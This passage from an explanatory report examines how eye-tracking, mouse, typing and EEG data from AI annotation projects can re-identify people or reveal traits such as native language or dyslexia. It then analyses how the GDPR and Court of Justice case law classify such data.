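Lohr and colleagues also estimate that in a pool of about 148,000 people, the software's closest match would be no better than a guess. This figure is rough because they measured rank-1 rates only in pools of up to 5,000 and then extended a curve of the form a√N + b, where N is the size of the pool. Such a curve eventually falls below zero, which a real identification rate can't do, so it was bound to cross the level of chance somewhere. The limit doesn't protect annotators, whose pools usually contain dozens or perhaps hundreds of people.

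### Linking recordings from different devices

A public dataset becomes more dangerous if someone can match it with recordings from another device, such as a participant's headset at home. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage Using Eye Movement Biometrics* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) tested this with 21 people and three eye trackers. The stored embeddings came from people reading in front of an EyeLink 1000, the same type of laboratory tracker that recorded the network's training data.

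| Source of the new recording | Equal error rate, 5 seconds | Equal error rate, 60 seconds | Rank-1 rate, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink, following a jumping dot | 5.61% | 2.89% | 95.65% |
| Vive headset, reading | 32.23% | 34.99% | 15% |
| MindLink wearable tracker, reading | 49.13% | 44.79% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 4.8% |

The network recognised nearly everyone on the original device, the EyeLink, even though they were doing a different task. It did much worse with the Vive, whose recordings were made about 23 months apart from the EyeLink ones. It failed with the MindLink, even though that tracker recorded people at the same time as the EyeLink, from the other eye. Signal quality probably explains these results. The average error was 0.63 degrees for the EyeLink, 1.0 for the Vive and 2.09 for the MindLink. When plotted, the embeddings formed three clusters, one for each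 device.

The evidence that linkage works at all is weak. With about 20 people, a rank-1 rate of 15% means about three correct matches, where guessing would give one on average. Guessing would produce three or more about 8% of the time. The equal error rate for the Vive is better evidence, but it also comes from only about 20 people.

However, Aziz and Komogortsev assumed an attacker who could not retrain the network. They note that adjusting it with data from all three devices could have improved the results. Someone with recordings of many people on both devices could do this, so the failure with the MindLink does not guarantee that people can't be identified from a recording.

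### Mouse movements

Mouse recordings can also identify people. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned 125 consecutive mouse movements into an image and gave it to a network originally trained on photographs. In their best format, each pixel represents the distance between two of the 125 positions, and colour shows how fast the pointer was moving. One version also includes where on the screen the movements took place.

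| Dataset | People | Conditions | Lowest equal error rate with screen position | Lowest equal error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFL | 21 | own computers | 0.59% | 2.41% |
| TWOS | 24 | stock-trading game | 4.27% | 10.88% |
| ChaoShen | 28 | same mouse and monitor for all | 6.16% | 8.80% |
| Balabit, other users as impostors | 10 | remote office work | 5.21% | 6.67% |
| Balabit, unknown impostors | 10 | remote office work | 12.70% | 13.12% |

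The 0.59% figure probably overstates how well behaviour alone identifies people. People in that dataset used their own computers, and the images contain information about screen size, so the network may have partly recognised the equipment. ChaoShen is a better test in this respect because everyone used the same mouse and monitor.

In DFL, TWOS and ChaoShen, the network was trained on the first two thirds of each session and tested on the last third, so it was never tested on recognising someone who came back another day. Balabit uses separate sessions, and its error rate more than doubled, to about 13%, when the impostors were people whose movements the network had never seen. That rate may be more realistic for matching a recording against strangers, although it is based on only ten people.

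In tests on *BEACON* (2026), a dataset of behaviour during computer games, the best networks correctly identified the player from ten seconds of mouse data more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to the high recording rate, over 500 readings per second, and to the distinctive way skilled players aim. IFLLM has about one fiftieth as many readings per second, and its workers were mostly scrolling through text.

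A mouse log recorded at a low rate can still identify a person. In *The Gaze and Mouse Signal as additional Source for User Fingerprints*, Fuhl, Weber and Eivazi (2021) discarded the timing, divided the screen into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and calculated the share of the recording that fell into each cell. With ten recordings from each of 80 people, software picked out the right person up to 98.4% of the time. This figure also needs caution because the participants chose their own device, websites and activities, so a habit such as keeping one program open in the same corner could have identified them. Someone who wants to link two sessions could still use such a habit, just as they could use the way a person moves the mouse.

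### Typing rhythm

Software can recognise typists from how long they hold each key and pause between keys. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly this stops working. They used recordings of 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. They used four methods to compare each attempt with earlier ones by the same person and by others.

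When the recordings came from the same week, the equal error rate ranged from 14.6% for the best method to 27.2% for the worst. After seven weeks, it ranged from 25.5% to 37.1%. On average, each extra week raised the chance of a wrong decision by 1.7 percentage points. Partway through, a COVID-19 lockdown forced participants to switch from university computers to their own, but the switch added only about half a percentage point.

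These are weak results for a security system. When set to allow 1% false acceptances, the methods rejected the right person 80% to 95% of the time. But the passwords had only 6 to 12 characters. A worker who asks a chatbot several questions types far more, although the words differ each time, which makes the comparison harder. A team that doesn't need typing rhythm can avoid this risk by not storing the time of each key press.

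### What carries over to a webcam

IFLLM recorded webcam gaze about ten times a second. No published study appears to have tested how well a sequence of gaze positions recorded at that rate identifies people. The closest studies use faster recordings or discard the order of the positions.

Prasse, Jäger and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship between Eye Tracking Resolution and Performance*, reduced recordings from a laboratory eye tracker in steps from 1,000 to 31 readings per second. The people rested their chins on a support, and the test recordings came from a session at least a week after the earlier ones. The equal error rate rose from 6.7% to 17.8% with ten seconds of data, and from 11.2% to 31.3% with one second. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred below 125 readings per second.

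The error rate would probably rise further at ten readings per second. A saccade, the jump from one fixation to the next, lasts about 50 milliseconds on average. Readings taken every 100 milliseconds will miss many saccades entirely and can't show the speed of the others, which the velocity-based networks use. A typical fixation of 250 milliseconds still gets two or three readings. A slow recording therefore shows roughly where people look and for how long, but it shows little about how their eyes move in between.

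Studies suggest that gaze data from a webcam may be enough to identify a person in a small group. *EyeSeeIdentity* (Abdrabou, Hassib and colleagues, 2024) recorded 39 people at home with their own webcams, at 33 readings per second. Each person looked at 30 photographs, including ten of their own, three times each. A random forest identified people with 85% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for guessing.

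But each person took part in only one viewing session, with the same chair, lighting and calibration throughout. Average saccade length was among the most useful features, and when measured in pixels it depends partly on the screen's size and resolution. People may also look at their own holiday photographs differently from how they read a chatbot's answer. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether Abdrabou and colleagues could have recognised the same people a week later, on another computer, while they read text.

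A smaller experiment by Fuhl and colleagues is the closest to IFLLM because it also used WebGazer. Six people visited a fixed selection of websites on two shared computers, and recalibrated before each recording of at least five minutes. The researchers again reduced each recording to a 10 by 10 grid. Gaze identified the right person in 80.6% of the test recordings and mouse movements in 69.4%, compared with 16.7% by guessing. Browser and computer details identified people no better than guessing, as expected when everyone shares the same machines.

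This design rules out the most obvious equipment clues. But the 80.6% figure is based on 29 of 36 recordings, with a margin of error from about 65% to 90%, and six people are a very small pool. The result matters mainly because the grid contains no timing, so even a slow webcam could collect enough data to fill it. Five minutes at ten readings per second would give 3,000 positions for 100 cells. A team therefore can't assume that its data are anonymous because its webcam is slow and imprecise.

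The amount and variety of data may matter as much as the sensor. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) tested one identification method on several datasets. The method identified 85% of people in a dataset where they had viewed 50 panoramic images, but only 2.7% in another, where guessing would give 2.3%. The researchers conclude that people become easier to re-identify as recordings from different contexts accumulate. Crowd workers who return for dozens of tasks accumulate recordings in this way.

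### Testing a project's own recordings

Published results depend heavily on the device, the task and the pool, so a team should run an identification test on its own data before sharing it. IFLLM would be a good place to start because its recordings are public and many of its workers completed several tasks.

How the team splits the data matters most. On Chang and colleagues' site, workers who picked several topics went straight from one to the next without recalibrating. Software trained on the first topic and tested on the second may recognise the calibration or the chair's position rather than the person. The test recordings should come from a later login, preferably on another day. A comparison with software given only the screen size, browser and recording rate would show how much of the result comes from equipment. If that software does equally well, the team still has a privacy problem,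 but removing those details may solve it.

The team should test every version of the data that it plans to keep or publish. For IFLLM, this means the 50 summary features as well as the full log of positions, because the 10 by 10 grids show that summaries can still identify people. It would be useful to report the rank-1 rate next to the rate for guessing, and the average length of the shortlist that contains the right person nine times out of ten. Annotators can learn very little about their chances of being identified from an equal error rate alone.

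A good result can also become out of date. In the headset study, the equal error rate for the line of sight fell from 19% to 4% only because the network was trained on data from more people. A company with a larger collection could later identify people the team's own test couldn't, and the team can't take back copies that others have already downloaded.

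## Checking what a recording reveals about health, origin and state of mind

A team that already knows who its annotators are may still learn things from their recordings that the annotators never meant to share. Predicting a trait that someone did not disclose, such as a health condition or native language, is called attribute inference. Kröger, Lutz and Müller (2020), in *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?*, reviewed what researchers, inventors and companies have tried to infer from people's eyes. Their list includes personality, ethnic background, age, gender, skills, preferences, emotions, sleepiness, drug use, and physical and mental health. The health conditions include Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, autism, depression and schizophrenia.

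The review lists possible inferences without ranking them by accuracy. It includes both studies that found a difference between two groups' averages and studies that classified individuals. Many of the experiments used material, such as pictures of food, drugs or faces, that an annotator comparing chatbot answers would not normally see. Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tested many of the methods only in laboratories, and that the same eye movement can have different causes. A long look at a face, for example, may mean attraction, dislike, confusion or recognition. The list helps a team decide what to ask about a recording, but it does not help them judge how serious the risks are.

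Annotators of text spend most of their time reading, so the most relevant evidence comes from research on predicting people's characteristics from their gaze as they read, which Jakobi and colleagues call reader inference.

### Native language

People's first language affects how they read a second one. Japanese has no articles, for example, so a Japanese speaker might spend a different amount of time on the word "the" than a Spanish speaker would. Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Native Language from Gaze*, were the first to show that software can use such differences to predict a reader's native language. They recorded 145 learners of English who spoke Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish. Each person read 156 newspaper sentences, half of them the same for everyone, while a laboratory eye tracker took 1,000 readings per second. The method works like this:

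1. Software measures how long the reader's eyes rest on each word, and on each run of two or three words.
2. It divides each time by the reader's own average for that sentence. If someone spends 300 milliseconds on a word and averages 240 per word, the result is 1.25. Slow readers therefore don't stand out just because they are slow.
3. A simple statistical model multiplies these numbers by weights that it has learned for each language, and picks the language with the highest total.

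On the shared sentences, the model was right 71% of the time, compared with 25.5% for always naming the largest group. The other sentences were different for each person, so the model could not compare people's times on the same words. The researchers instead averaged the times over types of word, such as nouns or words of a certain length, and accuracy fell to 51%. Accuracy on these sentences also depended on which languages the model had to tell apart. When it had to choose only between Spanish and Japanese, it was right 85% of the time, but between Portuguese and Spanish it did no better than guessing.

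Skerath, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *Native Language Prediction from Gaze*, repeated the experiment with 149 people and seven native languages, including English. Everyone read the same text, and the model identified their native language correctly 81% of the time. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 15% of the time. The recordings came from 12 laboratories around the world, and if each mainly recruited speakers of the local language, the model's accuracy may partly reflect differences between laboratories.

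Another result makes this harder to rule out. Berzak and colleagues found that their model tended to confuse languages that were similar in grammar and origin, which suggested that it was really detecting the influence of language. Skerath and colleagues found almost no relationship between how similar two languages were and how often their model confused them (a correlation of 0.06).

In a project like IFLLM, workers ask their own questions and so read different answers. This makes the 51% result the better guide, though it comes from a far better sensor than a webcam. The workers' typed questions may also contain clues to their native language, so removing the gaze data might not hide it.

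### Language proficiency

*Assessing Language Proficiency from Eye Movements in Reading* (Berzak, Katz and Levy, 2018) proposed measuring how well people know English by how closely their eye movements resemble those of native speakers. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (Frenkel, Falah and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 1,265 people reading whole passages in English as a second language.

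Their software describes each reader with a list of numbers, such as the average time spent on a word, the share of words skipped, and how much long or rare words slow the reader down. It puts these numbers on a common scale and averages the native speakers' lists. A reader's score is the cosine similarity between their list and that average, so people who read most like native speakers score highest.

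The researchers compared these scores with the results of ordinary English tests. The best version of the software produced scores that had correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 with the tests when it had no recordings of anyone reading the same passages. A correlation of 0.5 means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test results. Even the ordinary tests had correlations of only 0.55 to 0.61 with each other.

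Reading speed alone did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.48. The researchers also trained a model to predict results on a vocabulary test marked out of 100. Its average error was 8.1 points with eye movements and 8.5 with reading speed. Predicting the average mark for everyone gave an error of 9.9 points.

A team that replaces gaze or mouse logs with a less intrusive measure, the time spent on each answer, could still learn something about how well a person knows English, because the time and the length of the answer together give a rough reading speed. That speed would probably reveal less than in these experiments, where people read whole passages and answered questions about them, because someone choosing between two chatbot answers may skim one or stop to think.

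### Dyslexia

Dyslexia is a learning disability that affects reading and spelling. People with dyslexia tend to look at words for longer, make more fixations and jump back to earlier text more often. Researchers train software to detect dyslexia using the eye movements of people with and without a diagnosis, then test it on other people's recordings.

Studies usually report results as an AUC (area under the curve). For dyslexia, this is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen person with dyslexia a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

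*Eye-tracking based classification of Mandarin Chinese readers with and without dyslexia* (Haller, Säuberli and colleagues, 2022) studied children reading sentences aloud. *Automatic detection of dyslexia based on eye movements during reading in Russian* (Laurinavichyute, Lopukhina and Reich, 2025) used a larger group of children of different ages. *Fixation Sequences as Time Series* (Huber, Reich and Jäger, 2026) and *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) both analysed CopCo, a collection of Danish recordings. *EyeBench* compares many models on the same reader-inference tasks.

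| Study | Readers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Haller and colleagues | 62 Chinese children, 33 with dyslexia | 0.93 |
| Laurinavichyute and colleagues | 293 Russian children, 72 with dyslexia | 0.93 |
| Huber and colleagues, native speakers only | 36 readers of Danish, 18 with dyslexia | 0.99 |
| Huber and colleagues, with second-language readers | 53 readers of Danish, 18 with dyslexia | 0.92 |
| EyeBench, new readers, one passage | 57 readers of Danish | 0.85 |
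| EyeBench, new readers and new text, one passage | 57 readers of Danish | 0.75 |

The highest scores come from the easiest comparisons. Huber and colleagues advise caution about their score of 0.99 because the group was so small, and the score dropped once they included people reading Danish as a second language. Such readers may also read slowly and reread text, for reasons unrelated to dyslexia. Many annotators who judge English answers will also be reading in a second language.

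In the Russian study, 43 of the 72 children with dyslexia were labelled because of a test that counts how many words a child reads aloud correctly in one minute, so the software was partly using slow reading to predict slow reading. The results are still concerning because the AUC was 0.90 even when the software saw only one sentence of six to nine words. It was 0.87 without any fixation times or positions, though the software still had the children's age, school grade and gender, and apparently some properties of the words they looked at. Deleting the exact timings may therefore protect people less than a team expects.

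EyeBench comes closest to the conditions of an annotation project because it includes a test with new people reading new text. Its *CopCo TYP* results, which cover the dyslexia task, also give each model's balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of people with dyslexia whom the model identifies and the share of other people whom it correctly classifies as not having dyslexia. The best model reached 77.7% with new readers, but only 65.6% when the text was also new. Reading speed alone gave 57.7% and 50.6% in the same two tests, and guessing gives 50%.

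Gaze is much less informative about whether someone has understood a text. In EyeBench's largest comprehension task, the best model that used gaze had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for a model that used only the text. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) also found that any improvement from gaze tended to be small. One possible explanation is that dyslexia affects how someone reads every line, while misunderstanding a single point may change only a few fixations.

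Larger models have not helped much so far. *NLIR-BERT* (2026) found that a language model predicted native language no better than a simple regression, and attributed this to the small dataset. In *Automatic eye-movement-based screening for dyslexia using transformer pretraining*, a pre-trained model and a simpler one both reached an AUC of 0.94. If a shortage of recordings is limiting these methods, a company that tracks thousands of readers could do better than the published results.

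### What the reader is interested in

Someone who knows what was on the screen can learn about a person's interests without training a model, just by seeing which parts the person looked at longest. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a study of people's privacy concerns about augmented reality, cites research that links eye movements to sexual preference, body mass index and health, depending on what people were viewing.

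Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) note in *EyeSpy* that even slow, coarse gaze data show what holds someone's attention. They imagine a virtual reality app that displays messages about debt relief or rapid weight loss among other content. If a user keeps looking at one of these messages, the app's owner might infer that the user is worried about money or distressed about their body, and choose advertisements accordingly. They did not test this scenario, but it requires little more than a list of what the user looked at and for how long.

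A chatbot's answers can serve the same purpose. Suppose an answer about a medicine has one paragraph on dosage, one on cost and one on its effects during pregnancy. A reader who goes back to the third paragraph several times may have a personal reason, even if their question didn't mention pregnancy. The same could happen with a paragraph about a political party or a sexually transmitted infection. A webcam may be good enough to detect this, because identifying which paragraph someone is reading takes much less precision than identifying which word. People used to match gaze to text by drawing boxes on screenshots by hand, but *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) describes a browser plugin that analyses online reading as it happens.

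Gaze can also show what kind of reading someone is doing. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) found that software could tell fairly accurately whether people were reading normally or looking for particular information. In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what the reader was looking for.

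None of this proves that someone has a personal interest in a topic. An annotator may linger on the pregnancy paragraph because it is badly written or because they suspect an error. Gaze reveals more when people choose the topics, as they did in IFLLM, than when the project assigns them. The conversation will often reveal more than the gaze, but people have much less control over where their eyes linger than over what they type.

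Removing the camera would only partly solve this problem. In IFLLM, the pointer followed the eyes closely when workers scrolled through long answers, so a mouse log or a record of how long each paragraph was visible could reveal the same interests. Recording only the total time for the whole answer would not reveal them.

### Pupils, hands and brain activity

Pupil size and skin conductance both tend to increase when people are alert or emotional, but neither shows which emotion someone feels. Kröger and colleagues note that a sudden change in pupil size may come from pain, sexual arousal, interest, happiness or anger, or just from noise or a change in the light. The risk is greater when a dataset also contains the text the person was reading, as OASST-ETC does, because the text may suggest what caused the reaction. IFLLM did not store pupil size.

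Typing and mouse movements can show signs of diseases that affect movement. Parkinson's disease can slow the fingers and make their timing less regular, so researchers have looked for early signs of it in how long people hold down each key. The disease can also cause a tremor, usually of about four to six cycles per second. A mouse log could show this tremor only if it records positions often enough. Software needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a regular movement, so a log with ten positions per second, like IFLLM's, can capture only tremors slower than five cycles per second. BEACON's gaming recordings, with over 500 readings per second, are fast enough in principle.

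Brain recordings may reveal both lasting traits and passing states. Haller and colleagues mention earlier work that used EEG to detect dyslexia, and Mihić Zidar and colleagues used it to estimate mental workload and agreement during conversations with an AI system. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* (Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models recognise from EEG and gaze what kind of reading someone was doing, including people whose data the model had not seen. There is much less evidence on what EEG collected for alignment would reveal about health, so a team has little basis for promising participants that it reveals nothing.

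### Why a good test score can mislead

Nearly all accuracy figures for reading come from expensive equipment. EyeBench accepts only datasets with at least 500 measurements per second, whereas IFLLM has about ten. Webcams often can't identify which word someone is looking at, which laboratory trackers usually can. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how reliable webcam gaze data is for individual participants in behavioural research. It would be wrong to assume that a webcam can detect dyslexia as well as a laboratory tracker, but nobody has shown that it can't.

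A method may also work less well on a different group of people. Materazzini, Morciano and colleagues (2025), in *Combine Virtual Reality and Machine-Learning to Identify the Presence of Dyslexia*, used reading and self-esteem tests in a headset to identify students with dyslexia. Their method was 87.5% accurate for Italian students but only 66.6% accurate for Spanish ones.

A test's results also depend on how many of the people tested have the condition. More than half of the Chinese children in Haller and colleagues' study had dyslexia, but the same researchers give estimates of 3% to 7% for the whole population, and Laurinavichyute and colleagues give 9% to 12%. When a condition is uncommon, even a fairly accurate test can flag more people without it than with it.

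Suppose a company tests 1,000 annotators, 7% of whom have dyslexia. The test flags 80% of the people with dyslexia (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dyslexia | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Without dyslexia | 186 | 744 | 930 |
| Total | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 242 people flagged have dyslexia, or 23%. In general, if p is the share of people with the condition,

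share of flagged people who have it = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

In a study where half the participants had dyslexia, 80% of the people flagged by the same test would have it. Among the 1,000 annotators, only 40% of those flagged would have dyslexia even if sensitivity and specificity were both raised to 90%. If both were 65.6%, in line with EyeBench's result for new readers and new text, the figure would be about 13%.

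This is far too low for a diagnosis, but it could still be useful to someone who wants to target a group. An advertiser, for example, can tolerate being wrong about most of the people who see an advertisement. In the illustration, dyslexia is more than three times as common among the flagged annotators as among annotators in general.

### Wrong inferences also harm people

Unreliable inferences can still threaten privacy, because a false conclusion can harm someone as much as a true one if an organisation acts on it. Suppose the company in the illustration stops giving long texts to the annotators it has flagged. Then 186 people lose work because of a condition they don't have, along with the 56 who have dyslexia and chose not to mention it. They may never learn why, and anyone who does may have to discuss their health to correct the mistake.

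The errors can also affect some groups more than others. Frenkel and colleagues found that people whose native languages are less like English tended to get lower eye-movement scores than other people with the same vocabulary test result. The relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18), but a company that used the scores to choose annotators would disadvantage the same groups each time.

A person with an unfairly low score would probably get another one if they repeated the test, because the scores were very consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between the two halves of a person's reading. The researchers removed most of the bias by adjusting each score for the distance between the reader's native language and English. But a company can only make this correction if it knows each person's native language, so making the inference fairer would mean collecting or inferring more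 personal data.

A team can investigate these risks without asking its annotators about their health, because EyeBench's recordings are public and already include dyslexia diagnoses and vocabulary scores. The team could reduce the recordings to ten gaze samples per second, add errors as large as a webcam's, and test how well software still predicts each trait for new people reading new text. It should run the same test on reading speed alone, because a project that gives up gaze tracking may still record how long people spend on each answer.

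## Working out how the GDPR classes the data

A team's duties under the GDPR depend on the kind of data it records, so the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) has to classify each signal before recording starts. It first asks whether the data are personal, because the GDPR covers only personal data. It then asks whether they are biometric, and finally whether they fall into the special categories, which Article 9 prohibits processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

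The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so a Californian company that tracks how workers in Spain move the mouse may need to work out how the GDPR classes its data.

### Whether the recording is personal data

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.

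Behavioural signals usually meet the "relating to" part of the GDPR's definition of personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice of the EU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A gaze log meets this test because it records one reader's eye movements. Stated preferences probably meet it too. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court found that people's written comments related to them because the comments reflected their personal opinions. Choosing one chatbot answer over another also expresses an opinion, though a less personal one.

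Whether someone is identifiable is harder to decide. Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the controller must consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including singling them out from a group. That likelihood depends on factors such as cost, time and technology. The Court held in *Breyer* (2016) that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids the identification, or if it would take so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant.

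Suppose a team in the EU had collected IFLLM. As long as the logs contained workers' account numbers, they would be personal data, because the crowdsourcing platform can link the numbers to its customers' accounts. If the team replaced the numbers with codes but kept the list matching codes to numbers, it would have pseudonymised the data, but they would still be personal data for the team.

If the team destroys the list, the answer depends on whether someone could recognise a worker from what remains. Even gaze or mouse data that only narrow the pool to a few people could identify a worker when combined with demographic details or typed questions. Recital 26 also mentions technological developments, so the team can't rely on today's error rates. It would need good evidence before calling such a dataset anonymous.

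### When someone else holds the coded recordings

Often one organisation records people's behaviour and another trains the model. *EDPS v SRB* concerned a similar division of work. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It labelled each comment with a code and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list linking codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions use personal data, that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

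In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice rejected the idea that coded data are always personal for everyone who holds them. Whether they are personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The original controller still has a duty to inform those people, as the law firm De Bandt stresses in *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'*. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but it matters for companies because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as that regulation, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

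An annotation company might record gaze and send coded recordings to an AI laboratory. The recordings are personal data for the company, so when it collects them it must tell annotators which laboratory, or at least what kind of recipient, will receive them. They may not be personal data for the laboratory if it has no realistic way to identify the annotators. But a laboratory whose parent company sells headsets may hold labelled recordings of some of the same people, which might let it identify them. A contract that forbids re-identification would help, but *Breyer* refers to identification prohibited by law, and it is unclear how much weight a contractual ban carries.

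A public dataset is riskier because the team doesn't know who will download it. In a 2023 case (C-319/22), the Court held that vehicle identification numbers can be personal data for a recipient who can reasonably link them to an owner, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplies them. By the same logic, a team that publishes gaze recordings should consider whether a well-equipped downloader could identify the people recorded, as well as whether the team itself could.

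### Whether it is biometric data

Article 4(14) has four elements, and data must satisfy all of them to be biometric:

- They are personal data. Recordings that are truly anonymous drop out here.
- They result from "specific technical processing". Under Recital 51, a photograph counts only if someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Stored webcam video should be treated in the same way. The 128-number embedding from Lohr and colleagues' identity check clearly qualifies. Gaze coordinates are a borderline case, because software computes them from images of the eyes, but only to find out where the person is looking.
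- They relate to physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Gaze, mouse movements, typing rhythm and brain activity all do.
- They allow or confirm the unique identification of the person.

The GDPR doesn't specify how reliable the identification must be. The best version of the headset check met an industry standard for logins, so the data it used would almost certainly count as biometric data. A recording that only gives an attacker a shortlist does not uniquely identify anyone by itself. Webcam gaze and slow mouse logs are harder to classify, because nobody has tested them on a large pool of people over several days.

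It is also debatable whether data "allow" identification if their holder never tries it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same definition in UK law. In its guidance, the ICO considers whether technology has extracted or analysed the data and whether they can uniquely identify the person. On this approach, a detailed gaze recording can be biometric data even if the team uses it only to predict preferences. On a narrower reading, the recording would become biometric data only once someone had turned it into an identity template.

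Data does not fall under Article 9 just because it is biometric. However, Article 9(4) lets EU countries set further conditions for biometric data, so a team should also check national law.

### Why the purpose matters

Article 9 covers biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A team that uses gaze solely to train a reward model wants to know which answer the reader preferred, and it either already knows who the reader is or doesn't care. Its gaze data may therefore fall outside this part of Article 9 even if they could be used to identify someone.

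The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, supports this reading in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It gives the example of a shop whose cameras estimate customers' age and gender to choose advertisements. If the system doesn't create templates to identify people, it doesn't process biometric data in the sense of Article 9. But if the shop wants to recognise returning customers, its purpose is unique identification from the start, even if it never learns their names.

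Annotation projects could easily bring their data under Article 9. A crowdsourcing company would do so if it compared typing rhythms to catch workers who hold two accounts, or used gaze to confirm that the person who passed the entry test is doing the work. So would a researcher who used a public gaze dataset to recognise individuals, whatever the dataset's original purpose.

The identity test that a team should run before sharing its recordings works by matching them to individuals. Although the test is meant to protect people, a strict regulator could treat this matching as processing for the purpose of unique identification. The simplest solution is to describe the test to participants in advance and ask for their explicit consent.

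### Health data that a team collects directly

Article 9 also covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. These categories have no such requirement about identification.

Some data in an alignment project plainly concern health. A laboratory may ask volunteers about epilepsy, medication or eyesight before it fits an EEG cap or calibrates an eye tracker. The answers are health data even if the condition is minor. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that a website's statement that someone had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds was health data. Answers from people the laboratory turns away are health data too.

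Pupil size, skin conductance and brain activity are harder to classify. Recital 35 counts information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, whatever its source, and read literally this could include any of these signals. But Article 4(15) limits health data to data that reveal something about the person's health status. A momentary widening of the pupil usually reveals nothing about health. An hour of raw EEG might, because doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, so a team that records it would struggle to argue that the recording can't concern health.

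### Traits that a recording reveals indirectly

The remaining way for data to fall under Article 9 is the most important for gaze and mouse data. The Court of Justice has held in three judgments that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

The earliest, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing such data amounts to processing special category data. It accepted that "concerning", the word Article 9 uses for health and sexual orientation, might suggest a more direct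 link than "revealing", but found that the purpose of the GDPR called for reading both words broadly.

*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) extended the reasoning to online tracking. Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. Some of those sites related to Article 9 subjects, such as gay dating sites or political parties' sites. The Court held that collecting and linking such data is special category processing if it allows sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or the company wanted it. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

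In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and order, and the Court held that these were health data even if the medicine required no prescription. The customer might have been buying it for someone else, but the Court considered it enough that the order revealed something about the customer's health with a certain degree of probability.

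### How far the broad reading goes

One can read these judgments to mean that Article 9 covers any data that can reveal a sensitive trait. On this reading, a laboratory gaze recording is health data because software can use it to look for dyslexia, and it may also reveal ethnic origin if it shows someone's native language. It doesn't matter what the team intends or that the software is often wrong. This reading fits the language of the judgments and the aim of Article 9, which is to prevent harm before anyone draws the inference, since it may be too late to protect annotators once a company has sorted them by health.

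The objection is that almost any data would then be sensitive. Surnames can hint at ethnic origin, food orders at religion, and reading speed at a learning disability. Every website that logs how long people stay on a page would need an Article 9 exception. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, thought orders for non-prescription medicines should not count as health data because they allow only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health. The Court disagreed about the medicines, but the problem remains. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from CIPL, a think tank with many corporate members, argues that reading special categories too broadly diverts companies' limited compliance resources from the risks that matter most to people.

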